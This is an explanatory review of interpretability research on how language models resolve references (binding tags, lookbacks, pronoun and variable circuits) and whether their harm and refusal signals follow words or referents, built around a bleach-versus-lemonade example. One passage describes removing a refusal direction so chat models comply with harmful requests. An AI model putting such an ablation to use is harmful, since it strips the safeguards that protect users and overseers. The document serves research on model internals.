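# Whether Language Models Judge Harm Before or After Resolving What Words Refer To

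## What it means for harm to be judged before or after a reference is resolved

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in training to refuse requests that could cause harm. Researchers have found signals inside these models that track how harmful a request is and whether the model will refuse it. It is less clear whether the signals respond to the words of the request or to the things the words refer to. Words can sound more or less harmful than what they refer to.

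Following the request "Bottle A holds bleach, bottle B holds lemonade. Fill the children's cups from bottle A" would poison the children. Swapping the words "bleach" and "lemonade" makes the same instruction harmless. Both versions contain exactly the same words, so a filter that counts alarming words gives them the same score. To tell them apart, a model has to work out what "bottle A" refers to.

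That work is called reference resolution, and the thing an expression refers to is its referent. Here it takes two links. The first, coreference, connects the "bottle A" in the instruction to the "bottle A" in the opening sentence. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) defines coreference broadly as two or more expressions referring to the same entity, concept or event. In one of its examples, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school", and the grammar doesn't settle who "he" is. The second link, called binding, connects the bottle to its contents. Strictly speaking, the referent of "bottle A" is the bottle, but the danger lies in its contents, so for the question of harm, the reference counts as resolved only once the model has identified them.

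### Tokens, layers and positions

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation, and the series of activations at one position across the layers is that position's residual stream.

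Each layer changes the residual stream by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update (leaving out a rescaling step) as

h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where h(l) is the residual stream after layer l. Attention brings in information from other positions. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms what is already at the position. Unrolling the formula down to the bottom of the stack shows that the activation at any depth equals the original token's vector plus everything the layers have added since. This matters for the question of order. Unless some layer cancels it, the word as written remains available deep in the network, so a harm signal that appears late may still be a response to the word.

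The model's architecture lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, whatever the input. This restriction is called causal masking. In the bottle request, the activations at "bleach" therefore can't contain any information about the children or cups mentioned later. Even at the last "bottle", just before the final "A", the activations can't reflect whether the next word will be "A" or "B". Any difference in activations between the poisonous and harmless requests that depends on the referent must therefore arise at the final "A" or later.

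Chat models wrap the user's text in a fixed template, with markers that open the user's turn, close it and open the assistant's, so a few tokens follow the instruction. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that, because of causal masking, template tokens before the instruction carry no information about it, while those after it can gather all of it. Research on refusal often focuses on the last token of the instruction (in the bottle request, the full stop after "A") and the last token of the template, from which the model predicts the first word of its reply. Both tokens can draw on the whole request, but they may encode different things. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that harmfulness is encoded at the instruction's last token and refusal at the template's.

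### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. The simplest and most common kind is a linear probe, which computes its prediction as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Researchers could train one probe on the activations at the final "A" to predict whether the bottle holds bleach or lemonade, and another on the same activations to predict whether the request is harmful.

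Many properties also correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of activations. The usual way to find one is to subtract averages. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed

r(l, i) = μ(l, i) − ν(l, i),

where μ(l, i) is the mean activation at layer l and position i over the harmful prompts and ν(l, i) is the mean over the harmless ones. They did this for every layer and every template position after the instruction, then kept the vector that worked best for controlling refusal. The method picks up whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts. Their harmful instructions came from collections of malicious requests and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset, and such sets presumably differ in vocabulary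 as well as in harm. A direction found this way could reflect either. The two bottle requests do not have this problem, since their vocabulary is identical.

Steering means adding such a vector to the activations while the model runs, or removing it. Removing it means subtracting the part of each activation that lies along the direction: x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one. In 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues made the models refuse harmless requests by adding the vector and comply with harmful ones by removing it. This is good evidence that the direction matters to refusal. It is weak evidence about order, because they added the vector at all token positions of one layer and removed it at all positions of every layer. Such broad interventions cannot show where the model normally produces the signal or what processing comes before it. Barez and colleagues also caution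 that a model may represent refusal in other ways that nobody has yet identified.

Activation patching is more local. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one fact, runs the model on the source prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the destination prompt while replacing a chosen activation with the saved one. If the output moves towards what the source prompt produced, that activation carried the difference. In the bottle example, one could save the activation at the final "A" from the bleach version, insert it at the same place in the lemonade version, and see whether the model now refuses to pour lemonade.

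Patching an activation from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether it is sufficient to produce a refusal, while patching in the other direction tests whether the original activation was necessary for the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. They also warn that an activation taken from a late layer already reflects everything the earlier layers computed in its own run. If a patch works at layer 20, the information was present by that layer, but it may have been present since layer 8.

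### Two senses of "before"

"Before" can mean an earlier layer or an earlier token position, and claims about the order of harm and reference often leave open which.

At each position, layer 5 has to finish before layer 6 can begin, so earlier layers run first. But when a model processes a prompt, each layer handles all the positions in parallel. Calling one position "earlier" than others therefore means that its information can flow to them, and it doesn't have to finish before them.

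Experiments can show how much this one-way flow matters without looking inside the model. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven commercial models the same prompt twice in a row, so that every token of the second copy could draw on the whole of the first. Accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and significantly worsened in none. One test gave the models a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th, so a model that saw the prompt only once processed the names before it reached the request. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this test from 21% to 97%.

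The bottle request is sensitive to order in the same way. If the instruction comes first ("Fill the children's cups from bottle A. Bottle A holds bleach, bottle B holds lemonade."), the model's representation of "A" in the instruction cannot include the bottle's contents at any layer, because they are stated later. The model can connect the pouring to the bleach only at a later position. A probe on that first "A" would make it seem that the model had failed to resolve the reference, when the probe was just in the wrong place.

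Layers and positions together give only a partial order, because one activation can influence another only if it sits at a lower layer and at the same or an earlier position. Suppose one probe finds harm at layer 12 of the last template token, and another finds the contents of the bottle at layer 20 of the final "A". Harm came first by layer, but the referent came first by position. Neither activation can have affected the other, so the two results don't show whether the model derives harm from the referent or the referent from harm.

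All of this concerns a single pass over the prompt. When the model writes a reply, it adds one token at a time and runs again after each, so its earlier words become part of the input for later ones. If it writes "bottle A contains bleach" while reasoning about the request, the referent becomes a surface token (a word in the text as written), which even a purely word-based harm signal can respond to. Leviathan and colleagues observe that reasoning models often learn to restate parts of the user's request. When the researchers asked models to think step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference (5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties). The question of whether a model judges harm before or after resolving a reference is therefore clearest when it concerns the model's state before it has written anything.

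### Three events and three hypotheses

Three things have to happen in that first pass for the model to refuse the bleach request for the right reason, and an experiment can measure when each one happens.

The referent becomes readable when a probe at some layer and position can identify what bottle A contains on requests it was not trained on. Harm becomes readable when a probe can distinguish the poisonous version from the harmless one. A probe that labels both versions harmful is detecting the word "bleach". At a given position, refusal is determined from the layer where patching in the activation from the harmful run is enough to make the model refuse the harmless request. Harm and refusal need to be located separately because a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

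There are three hypotheses about the order of these events. Under the surface-first hypothesis, the model judges harm from surface tokens before it has resolved any references, and refusal follows from that judgment. Under the referent-first hypothesis, the model resolves references and then judges harm from the referents. Under the parallel hypothesis, the model does both, responding first to words and later to referents, and refusal depends on some combination of the two. The hypotheses make the following predictions for the two bottle requests.

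| Hypothesis | Harm signal before the contents of bottle A are readable | Harm signal afterwards | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface-first order | Present, and about equal in both versions | Still about equal | Both versions or neither |
| Referent-first order | None | Only where bottle A holds bleach | Only the bleach version |
| Parallel reading | Present, and about equal in both versions | An added signal where bottle A holds bleach | Depends on how the readings combine |

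Refusals alone can show that a model isn't relying only on surface tokens, provided it reliably refuses the bleach version and pours the lemonade. They are harder to interpret when the model responds to both versions in the same way. If it refuses both, it may be reacting to the word "bleach", or it may have resolved the reference correctly and still object, reasonably, to bleach standing next to children's cups. If it refuses neither, it may have lost track of which bottle is which, or it may have recognised the harm and failed to act on it.

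Parallel reading is the hardest of the three to pin down because its prediction depends on how the model combines the two readings. If either reading is enough to trigger a refusal, the model refuses both versions, and removing the referent-based reading from the bleach version changes nothing because the word-based reading still triggers the refusal. If the model needs both readings, it refuses only the bleach version, and removing the referent-based reading ends the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda call these arrangements OR and AND circuits and show that patching in only one direction can miss an input to either. Removing a single input to an OR circuit has no visible effect, and neither does supplying a single input to an AND circuit.

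A model that needs both readings treats the two bottle requests just as a referent-first model would, and patching the referent-based reading from one request to the other gives the same result in both models. To tell the models apart, we need to start with the bottle pair and add a request that refers to something dangerous by a harmless-sounding name, so that the words alone give no sign of danger.

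### Why readable does not mean used

Probes alone cannot establish whether a model judges harm before or after it resolves a reference. They can identify the first layer at which the referent is readable and the first at which harm is, but a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may never use it. Barez and colleagues give the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They list claims about what information a model uses among the improper uses of probing.

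*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a direct example from binding. A model sees a list pairing entities with obligations, then some distracting text, then a question about one of the entities. Ravulapalli and Chadha trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the question. With gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the probe identified the correct obligation on 73% of the trials that the model answered wrongly. In the bottle example, the equivalent would be a model whose activations show that bottle A holds bleach but which behaves as though the bottle held lemonade.

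Ravulapalli and Chadha are careful not to read too much into this gap. A wrong answer shows only that another option scored higher, so the right one may still be recoverable from the model's output scores. They trained one decoder on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, and another on its scores for the candidate answers. On the fully trained model's errors, they could detect no advantage for the activations. Steering towards the answer that the probe had found repaired 174 of 271 errors in that model, compared with 21 for a random direction of the same size. The later layers can therefore respond to the information when an intervention supplies it, but this result doesn't show whether they rely on the same direction without one.

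Probes can also mislead about timing. Suppose attention has copied "A", "B", "bleach" and "lemonade" to the final position, with some trace of their order, but the model has not yet matched the liquids to the bottles. A sufficiently flexible probe could learn to do the matching itself, which would make the referent appear to be resolved several layers before it is. Linear probes reduce this risk but can detect the referent too late, because they can miss information that the model represents in a more complicated form. The first layers at which the harm and referent probes succeed therefore depend partly on the probes themselves. The harm probe may also succeed earlier if its training prompts let it rely on vocabulary alone.

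Interventions come closer to answering the question. If removing a property from the activations changes the model's behaviour, the property probably contributed, provided the removal did not damage something else. If nothing changes, a redundant copy elsewhere may have produced the behaviour. The strongest evidence would come from a patch that changes only which liquid the model has bound to bottle A. If the harm signal at a higher layer changed to match, and the refusal then changed too, that would support the referent-first order. If the harm signal stayed the same and still determined the refusal, that would support the surface-first order. This experiment requires knowing where the model stores the link between a bottle and its contents.

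## How a model ties an entity to its attributes and looks them up

The model can learn that bottle A holds bleach only from the prompt, so it has to link the bottle to bleach in its activations while it processes the opening sentence, then look up that link when the instruction mentions bottle A. It stores the link and looks it up at different tokens and mostly at different layers.

### Tags shared by an entity and its attribute

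Much of the recent work on binding builds on Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who studied LLaMA-30b, an early open model from Meta, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They gave it prompts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model solves such tasks with abstract tags, which they call binding IDs. For the bottles, the account runs as follows:

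1. The model gives each pair in the prompt a tag that does not depend on the words in the pair. The first bottle and its liquid share tag 0, and the second bottle and its liquid share tag 1.
2. At "A", the activations encode the name of the bottle and tag 0.
3. At "bleach", they encode the liquid and tag 0.
4. When a question mentions bottle A, the model retrieves the liquid with the matching tag.

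If this is right, the activations at "bleach" need not contain any information about the name "A". Feng and Steinhardt therefore predict what they call factorizability, meaning that each token's activations hold its own word and tag, so an experimenter can replace them without disturbing those of other tokens. To test this, they ran the model on a second prompt with different names and countries, and patched the activations at its first country into the same place in the original prompt. They kept the activations at the later names and countries fixed. When asked about the first person, the model now favoured the capital of the new country, while its answers about the second person stayed the same. When they replaced the first person's name as well, the model linked the new name to the new country and had no clear answer for the old name.

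The second prediction, position independence, is that the model searches for a tag rather than a place in the text. LLaMA applies position information inside each attention step and doesn't store it in the residual stream, so the researchers could make an activation appear to sit elsewhere in the prompt. They moved the two names past each other until they had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. The answers barely changed, apart from a general preference for whichever country appeared later.

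The tags also turned out to have a simple form. Feng and Steinhardt modelled the activation at an attribute a with tag k as

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k),

where f(a) is a vector for the word and b(k) a vector for the tag. Averaging over 500 prompts, they estimated the difference between the two tag vectors, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Exchanging the tags on the names had the same effect, and exchanging both sets of tags brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length did almost nothing.

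A test of the surface-first and referent-first orders needs a patch close to this one. Exchanging the tags on "bleach" and "lemonade" should make the model treat bottle A as holding lemonade, without changing any words in the prompt. However, Feng and Steinhardt changed a token's activations at all layers together, so their results show which tokens matter but not which layers. They also found that in a multiple-choice task with lines such as "A: Positive", an instruction-tuned model called tulu-13b stored the letter itself, rather than a tag, in the activations at the end of the option. A request that lists its bottles as "A: bleach" and "B: lemonade" might trigger this direct form of binding, and exchanging tags would then have little effect.

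### Retrieving the word in two steps

Attention is well suited to matching tags. At each position t, an attention head compares a query vector q(t) with a key vector k(s) from each position s up to and including t. The weight it gives to position s is proportional to exp(q(t)·k(s)/√d), where d is the dimension of the vectors, and the head copies information mainly from the positions with the largest weights. If the query and a key both encode tag 0, the head attends to the key's position. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) locates binding features of this kind in small subspaces of the queries and keys of Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

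*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller scheme, called a lookback. In its stories, which resemble the bottle request, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside content the model may need later. The other, the pointer, moves to the token where that content is needed. The pointer shapes the query vector, the address shapes the key vector, and the match between them brings the content forward. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this arrangement because they process a story before seeing the question, and labelling the contents for later use takes less computation than preparing answers to every possible question.

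The reference information here is whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its kind. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, this information is present at the character and container tokens in layers 20 to 34. The model then performs two lookbacks. The first uses the character and container in the question to find the right drink, but it returns only whether that drink is the first or second. The second uses this result as a new pointer to fetch the drink's name.

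A patching experiment at the prompt's final token, the colon after "Answer", separates the two stages. In the original story, Carla's coffee comes second, and the correct answer is "coffee". A second story introduces Carla first and gives her tea. When the researchers patched the final token's activation from the second story into the first at layers beyond 56, the model output "tea", so the activation already encoded the word itself by then. When they patched at layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the patched activation must have encoded "first drink" without specifying which drink that was.

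If the bottle request works the same way, then for about 18 layers the last token carries the equivalent of "the first liquid" but not the fact that it is bleach. The model has identified the right item in the prompt, but a harm signal at that token cannot yet use the result of this lookup. The signal could still respond to the word "bleach" if another attention head had copied it there.

### When there are many bottles

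Order is enough to tell two drinks apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) showed in *Mixing Mechanisms* that it works much less well in longer lists. They studied nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, on prompts with up to 20 groups of entities. They found three ways of retrieving an entity:

- The positional mechanism uses the group's place in the list (the contents of the first bottle).
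- The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question (the contents of the bottle called A).
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer's own token (the word "bleach").

The reflexive mechanism is useful because causal masking prevents a token's activations from including information about later tokens. In "Bottle A holds bleach", the activations at "bleach" can include the bottle's name, so the model can later search by name. In "The bleach is in bottle A", they cannot, because the name comes afterwards. The model can instead carry a pointer to "bleach" forward to "A" and retrieve it when the bottle is mentioned again.

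To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers built pairs of prompts for which each would give a different answer. In one original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is about Tim. In its partner, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. They patched the last token's activation from the partner into the original. A positional signal means "second group" and gives jam, a lexical signal means "Ann" and gives ale, and a reflexive signal gives pie, the partner's answer.

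A patch that produces "pie" could have carried the answer itself rather than a pointer to it, so they repeated the test with a food, cod, that the original prompt did not mention. The activation did not make gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, answer "cod" when patched in at the last layer before retrieval, but it did when patched in one layer later. The earlier activation therefore held a pointer, which failed because the original prompt did not contain "cod".

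With 20 groups in the prompt, the positional mechanism governed gemma-2-2b-it's answers at the start and end of the list but only about 20% of those in the middle. Many of the remaining answers fell on groups close to the one the positional signal indicated, probably because the activations do not distinguish the middle positions well. A linear probe easily identified the first and last groups, but the middle ones overlapped, increasingly so as the list grew.

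Gur-Arieh and colleagues then modelled how the three signals combine. The score of the candidate answer in group i is

Y(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R},

where i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. The first term is a bell curve centred on i_P, with a width σ that depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two adds a fixed amount to a single group (the weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with the group). The researchers compared the model's predictions with gemma-2-2b-it's actual output probabilities, using a similarity measure that reaches 1 when the two are identical.

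| Version of the formula | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 |
| All three, but with a sharp positional signal in place of the bell curve | 0.85 |
| A sharp positional signal alone | 0.44 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |

A purely positional account therefore did worse than assuming nothing. How much the other two signals mattered depended on word order, as causal masking would suggest. When the answer came last in its group, as in "Bottle A holds bleach", leaving out the lexical term reduced the similarity to 0.75, while leaving out the reflexive term reduced it only to 0.92. When the answer came first, the figures were 0.94 and 0.69, respectively.

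Retrieval errors can make a model miss a hazard even when its harm judgment works correctly. If a prompt describes a storeroom of 20 bottles with bleach in the tenth, a model that relies on the positional signal may retrieve the contents of the ninth or eleventh instead and fill the cups without objection. Long prompts make such errors more likely. When the researchers added about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

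### Several facts about one bottle

A prompt may also say several things about each bottle, such as that bottle A holds bleach and belongs to the cleaner, while bottle B holds lemonade and belongs to the cook. A single tag for each bottle would not distinguish "bleach" from "cleaner". In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that models use something like a grid, with one index for the entity and another for the relation. "Bleach" would be in cell (1, 1), "cleaner" in (1, 2) and "lemonade" in (2, 1).

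They generated passages of several sentences and fitted a linear regression to predict both indices from the activation at each attribute. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five dimensions were enough for a near-perfect fit. The signal was strongest around layers 10 to 20 of 32 and peaked near layer 15. To test whether the model uses the grid, they moved an attribute's activation across it in small steps. The model's score for that attribute was highest inside the attribute's own cell and declined as the activation moved away. Disturbing the activations within the grid's subspace sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in random directions had little effect.

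The grid is an index that also partly reflects meaning. Relations with similar meanings lay closer together in it, so "works as" sat nearer to "serves as" than to "hates being". "Holds" and "used to hold" might also lie close together, but Dai and colleagues did not test that pair. The grid's location also varied with the subject matter. A regression fitted to one kind of passage often failed on another until the researchers shifted the activations by the average difference between the two kinds. Feng and Steinhardt had found that their tags transferred fairly well between tasks, but they had transferred differences between tags. If the shift is about the same for every cell, it cancels out of those differences, and the two findings agree.

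Dai and colleagues used machine-written text and posed most of their questions as analogies (one person is to a city as another person is to what?), so it is still uncertain how well the grid describes binding in ordinary requests.

### When the contents change

Halfway through a prompt, someone may empty bottle A or pour its contents into another bottle. A model could update its record of every bottle after each sentence, or it could keep the original links and work out the current contents only when a question requires them.

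Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* Their prompts described seven boxes, gave instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained two sets of linear probes on the residual stream of CodeLlama-13B at that final "the". The first set predicted which box each object was in, if any. For objects that the prompt mentioned, its accuracy stayed below 30% at every layer, against about 12% by chance. The second set predicted only whether an object was in the box named in the unfinished sentence, and its accuracy reached nearly 90%, against 50% by chance. The final token thus held the contents of one box and no consistent record of the rest. The model also did not seem to work through the changes one at a time from layer to layer, since a box's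 earlier contents were not readable at lower layers than its final contents.

Linear probes can miss information, but evidence from patching supports the same conclusion. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, told four Gemma and Llama models to swap the contents of two boxes, then asked what one box held. Patching the activation at the end of the swap instruction affected the answer about only one of the boxes. Patching at the final colon, just before the answer, had a stronger effect in all four models. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model leaves the original tags in place and redirects the lookup, so that after a swap it answers a question about the first box by searching for the second box's tag. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the model's 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy on this task, compared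 with 34% for random sets of the same size.

They also edited the tags in the queries and keys of the heads that direct this search. Changing the tag in the query switched the heads' attention to the other box and its object in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change. Changing the query and the keys together largely cancelled the effect, which is expected if the heads compare tags. In the two Llama models, changing the keys had a far larger effect than changing the queries, so an edit that works in one model family may do little in another.

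Now suppose the prompt says to swap the contents of bottles A and B before filling the cups from bottle B, so the cups would get bleach. According to Oh and Demberg, the activations at "bleach" still carry the tag of bottle A, and only the lookup at the end reflects the swap. A probe at "bleach" would therefore detect the arrangement before the swap.

Removal is less reliable. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama marks a removed object as gone altogether, regardless of which box it came from. When a prompt placed a hat in Box 3 and then said to remove the hat from Box 0, where there was no hat, CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When two boxes each held a pill and the prompt removed one, the models also left out the other pill in 56% and 27% of cases, respectively.

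The same flaw could be dangerous if bottles A and C both hold bleach. When the user says to empty the bleach out of C, the model may retrieve no bleach for A either. A harm signal based on the retrieved contents would then miss the danger, while one that responds to the word "bleach" could still activate because the word is in the prompt.

### Where bottle A becomes linked to bleach

The model stores the link between the bottle and the liquid at the word "bleach" in the opening sentence, the first token at which it has both. It retrieves the liquid at the last token before its answer. The table takes the layers that Prakash and colleagues measured for Llama and Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured for Gemma, and applies them to the bottle request.

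| What the activations hold | Token | Llama-3-70B-Instruct (80 layers) | gemma-2-2b-it (26 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liquid, with a tag for its bottle | "bleach" | 33–38 | 12–19 |
| A pointer to the liquid | Last token of the prompt | 34–52 | 16–18 |
| The liquid itself | Last token of the prompt | After 56 | From 19 |

In both models, the word reaches the last token roughly 70% of the way through the layers, though the models differ greatly in size. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and the ranges come from different tasks.

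The model's representation of the final "A" in "from bottle A" may never include the fact that the bottle contains bleach. Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens in gemma-2-2b-it on questions such as which box the medicine is in. When they stopped the last token from attending to the word "medicine" in the question at layers 11 to 16, accuracy dropped from 98% to 37%. But when they stopped that word from attending to any of the earlier objects and boxes, accuracy was still 90%. The word mainly supplied its own identity to the last token, where the lookup happened. Patching the final "A" from the bleach version of the request into the lemonade version might therefore change nothing, even in a model that resolves the reference correctly.

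Word order also changes this. When prompts named the answer first, as in "The bleach is in bottle A", the later mention needed a pointer from the earlier one, and blocking that step in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. In that phrasing, the final "A" does carry information specific to the bleach, but only a pointer to it.

In all these experiments, the model was explicitly asked for the missing item. A model told to "Fill the children's cups from bottle A" is not asked what the bottle contains, and could begin a compliant reply without looking it up. Since models seem to gather only the information needed at the end of the prompt, the link between bottle A and bleach may remain unused at the word "bleach" unless something in how the model processes the instruction triggers a lookup. If the user writes "it" instead of "bottle A", the model first has to work out which bottle to look up.

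## How pronouns, plural phrases and program variables are resolved

A pronoun such as "it" adds a step before the lookup. With "them", the model must also group several things together. In program code, one variable may point to another that points to a number. Researchers have traced all these cases inside models, using everyday sentences and short programs rather than harmful requests.

### Pronouns that depend on a later word

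In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) studied sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful". "He" refers to Paul here, but to George if the last word is "available". They replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared how strongly the model favoured each name to fill it. Then they swapped the activation at one token and layer between the two versions and measured how far the preference moved towards the other name.

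The main model was the largest version of ALBERT (12 layers, numbered 0 to 11). It preferred the right name in both versions for 31.5% of the 200 sentence pairs, compared with 94.1% for people. The main analysis covers only the pairs it got right. At the deciding word ("successful" or "available"), swaps in the early layers reversed the model's choice, and their effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps first had an effect at layer 6 for the blank, layer 7 for the remaining words, and layer 9 for the two names.

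Yamakoshi and colleagues conclude that information from the deciding word first collects at neutral tokens, such as a comma, and then moves to the two names. In the last layer, an attention head at the blank selects one of the names. The layer numbers only partly fit this account, because swaps at the blank mattered one layer earlier than swaps at the neutral tokens. When grammar alone determined the pronoun, as in "They tried to call George but … wasn't", the information moved more directly from the verb to the blank.

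These layer numbers do not apply to current chat models. ALBERT is a masked language model, which fills in blanks and lets every token attend to the words on both sides, so the activation at the blank can include information about the later word "successful". Chat models are decoders, which produce text from left to right under causal masking, so their activations at "he" cannot reflect "successful". A decoder can resolve the reference only at the deciding word or after it. In "Pour bottle A into bottle B until it is full", only the last word shows that "it" is bottle B.

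ALBERT also uses the same weights in every layer, so its 64 attention heads are available at every depth. A decoder learns separate heads for each layer, so the head needed for a particular step may exist at only one depth.

### Competing answers in current models

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten decoders trained to follow instructions. In a typical prompt, a technician goes by "they", a customer goes by "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The context supports "they", but the most recent pronoun is "she", and the stereotypical pronoun for a technician is "he".

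In six of the models, the researchers searched the layers for a part of the activation that changed the chosen pronoun when swapped between prompts, and they found one for each of the three influences. They then fitted a weighted formula, similar to the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues used for lists, to the output of all ten models. Its predictions closely matched the models' probabilities, scoring between 0.915 and 0.995 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The predictions depended mostly on recency and stereotype. In Qwen2.5-7B, leaving both out of the formula lowered the score from 0.915 to 0.700, while leaving out the link from the context made no difference.

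The influences can also work against each other. Switching off 11 heads that retrieve a person and their pronoun as a unit cut OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%. But switching off a single head that copies recent pronouns raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 46% to 90%. The Qwen model could evidently find the right pronoun, but it often copied a recent one instead.

If harm signals worked like this, the parallel hypothesis would describe them best, but the pronoun results don't show that they do. The results suggest that a model could take "it" to mean the wrong bottle simply because the prompt mentioned that bottle more recently.

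### How two people become "them"

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, used prompts such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which continues naturally with "them". If "sister" becomes "bike", "her" is more natural, because people don't usually wave at bikes. The researchers patched activations from the bike prompt into the sister prompt and measured how much the probability of "them" fell. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, they identified three kinds of attention head:

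- A pronoun interpretation head in layer 13 links pronouns already in the text to the people they stand for. It attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John".
- Plurality formation heads in layers 15 to 21 pick out a phrase that can count as a group.
- Two pronoun selection heads in layer 23 attend from the last token to whoever the next pronoun will refer to.

Layer 23 was the only layer whose attention output directly affected the probability of "them". Its selection heads attended to both Mary and her sister in the sister prompt, but mainly to Mary in the bike prompt.

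Changing these heads' keys and values at "sister" sharply reduced the probability of "them", while changing their queries at the last token had no effect on the prediction. The information that favours a plural therefore seems to be stored at the second member of the group and to reach the last token from there. But the comparison partly guarantees this result, because "sister" and "bike" are the words that differ between the prompts.

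The attention of the strongest formation head, in layer 17, depended on the connecting word. The head attended to the whole phrase in "Mary and her sister" but barely attended to the sister in "Mary with her sister", where the model was also less likely to predict "them". This attention pattern is weaker evidence than the patching. Dang and colleagues traced the formation heads' influence through the activation at "sister", but they explain it using attention from the last token. They also did not examine the MLPs closely, although patching a late one strongly affected the prediction.

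An instruction to "mix them" can be dangerous because of how two liquids react, so the model has to identify which two "them" refers to. If chat models group liquids the way Qwen3-1.7B groups people, they may take "them" to mean both liquids more readily after "bleach and vinegar" than after "bleach with vinegar", although the mixture is equally toxic.

Both decoder studies asked the model to choose a pronoun for people it had already read about. To interpret a request containing "it" or "them", a model has to do the reverse and find the referent from the pronoun. Of the heads described here, the one in layer 13 comes closest to that. When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the prompt, this head attended from that word to the whole of "Mary and her sister". Patching the head had a smaller effect, accounting for about a quarter of the difference in probability, and they think it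 may play no direct role in predicting the next pronoun.

### Following a chain of variables

With programs, researchers can control exactly how many links lie between a name and its value. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 programs. Each has 16 lines that set a variable equal to a digit or to another variable, followed by a line naming the variable whose value the model must give. The answer is up to four assignments away, and each program includes other chains of assignments as distractors. The trained model answered over 99.9% of new programs correctly.

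To follow a value through the model, the researchers changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched activations from the changed program into the original. Suppose the lines x = 4 and y = x appear somewhere after the first two lines of a program that ends with an instruction to print y. The results suggest the following sequence:

1. Until about layer 6, the value sits at the token "4", where the activation also identifies the variable x.
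2. In layers 6 and 7, attention heads copy the value to the "x" in "y = x".
3. By layer 10, the value has reached the "y" in the last line.
4. In layer 11, three heads move it to the final token, and the model outputs 4.

After the second step, the activation at "x" encodes what the variable refers to. The model stores numbers and variable names in separate parts of the activation. Swapping only the part for numbers between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the part for names did so in 87%.

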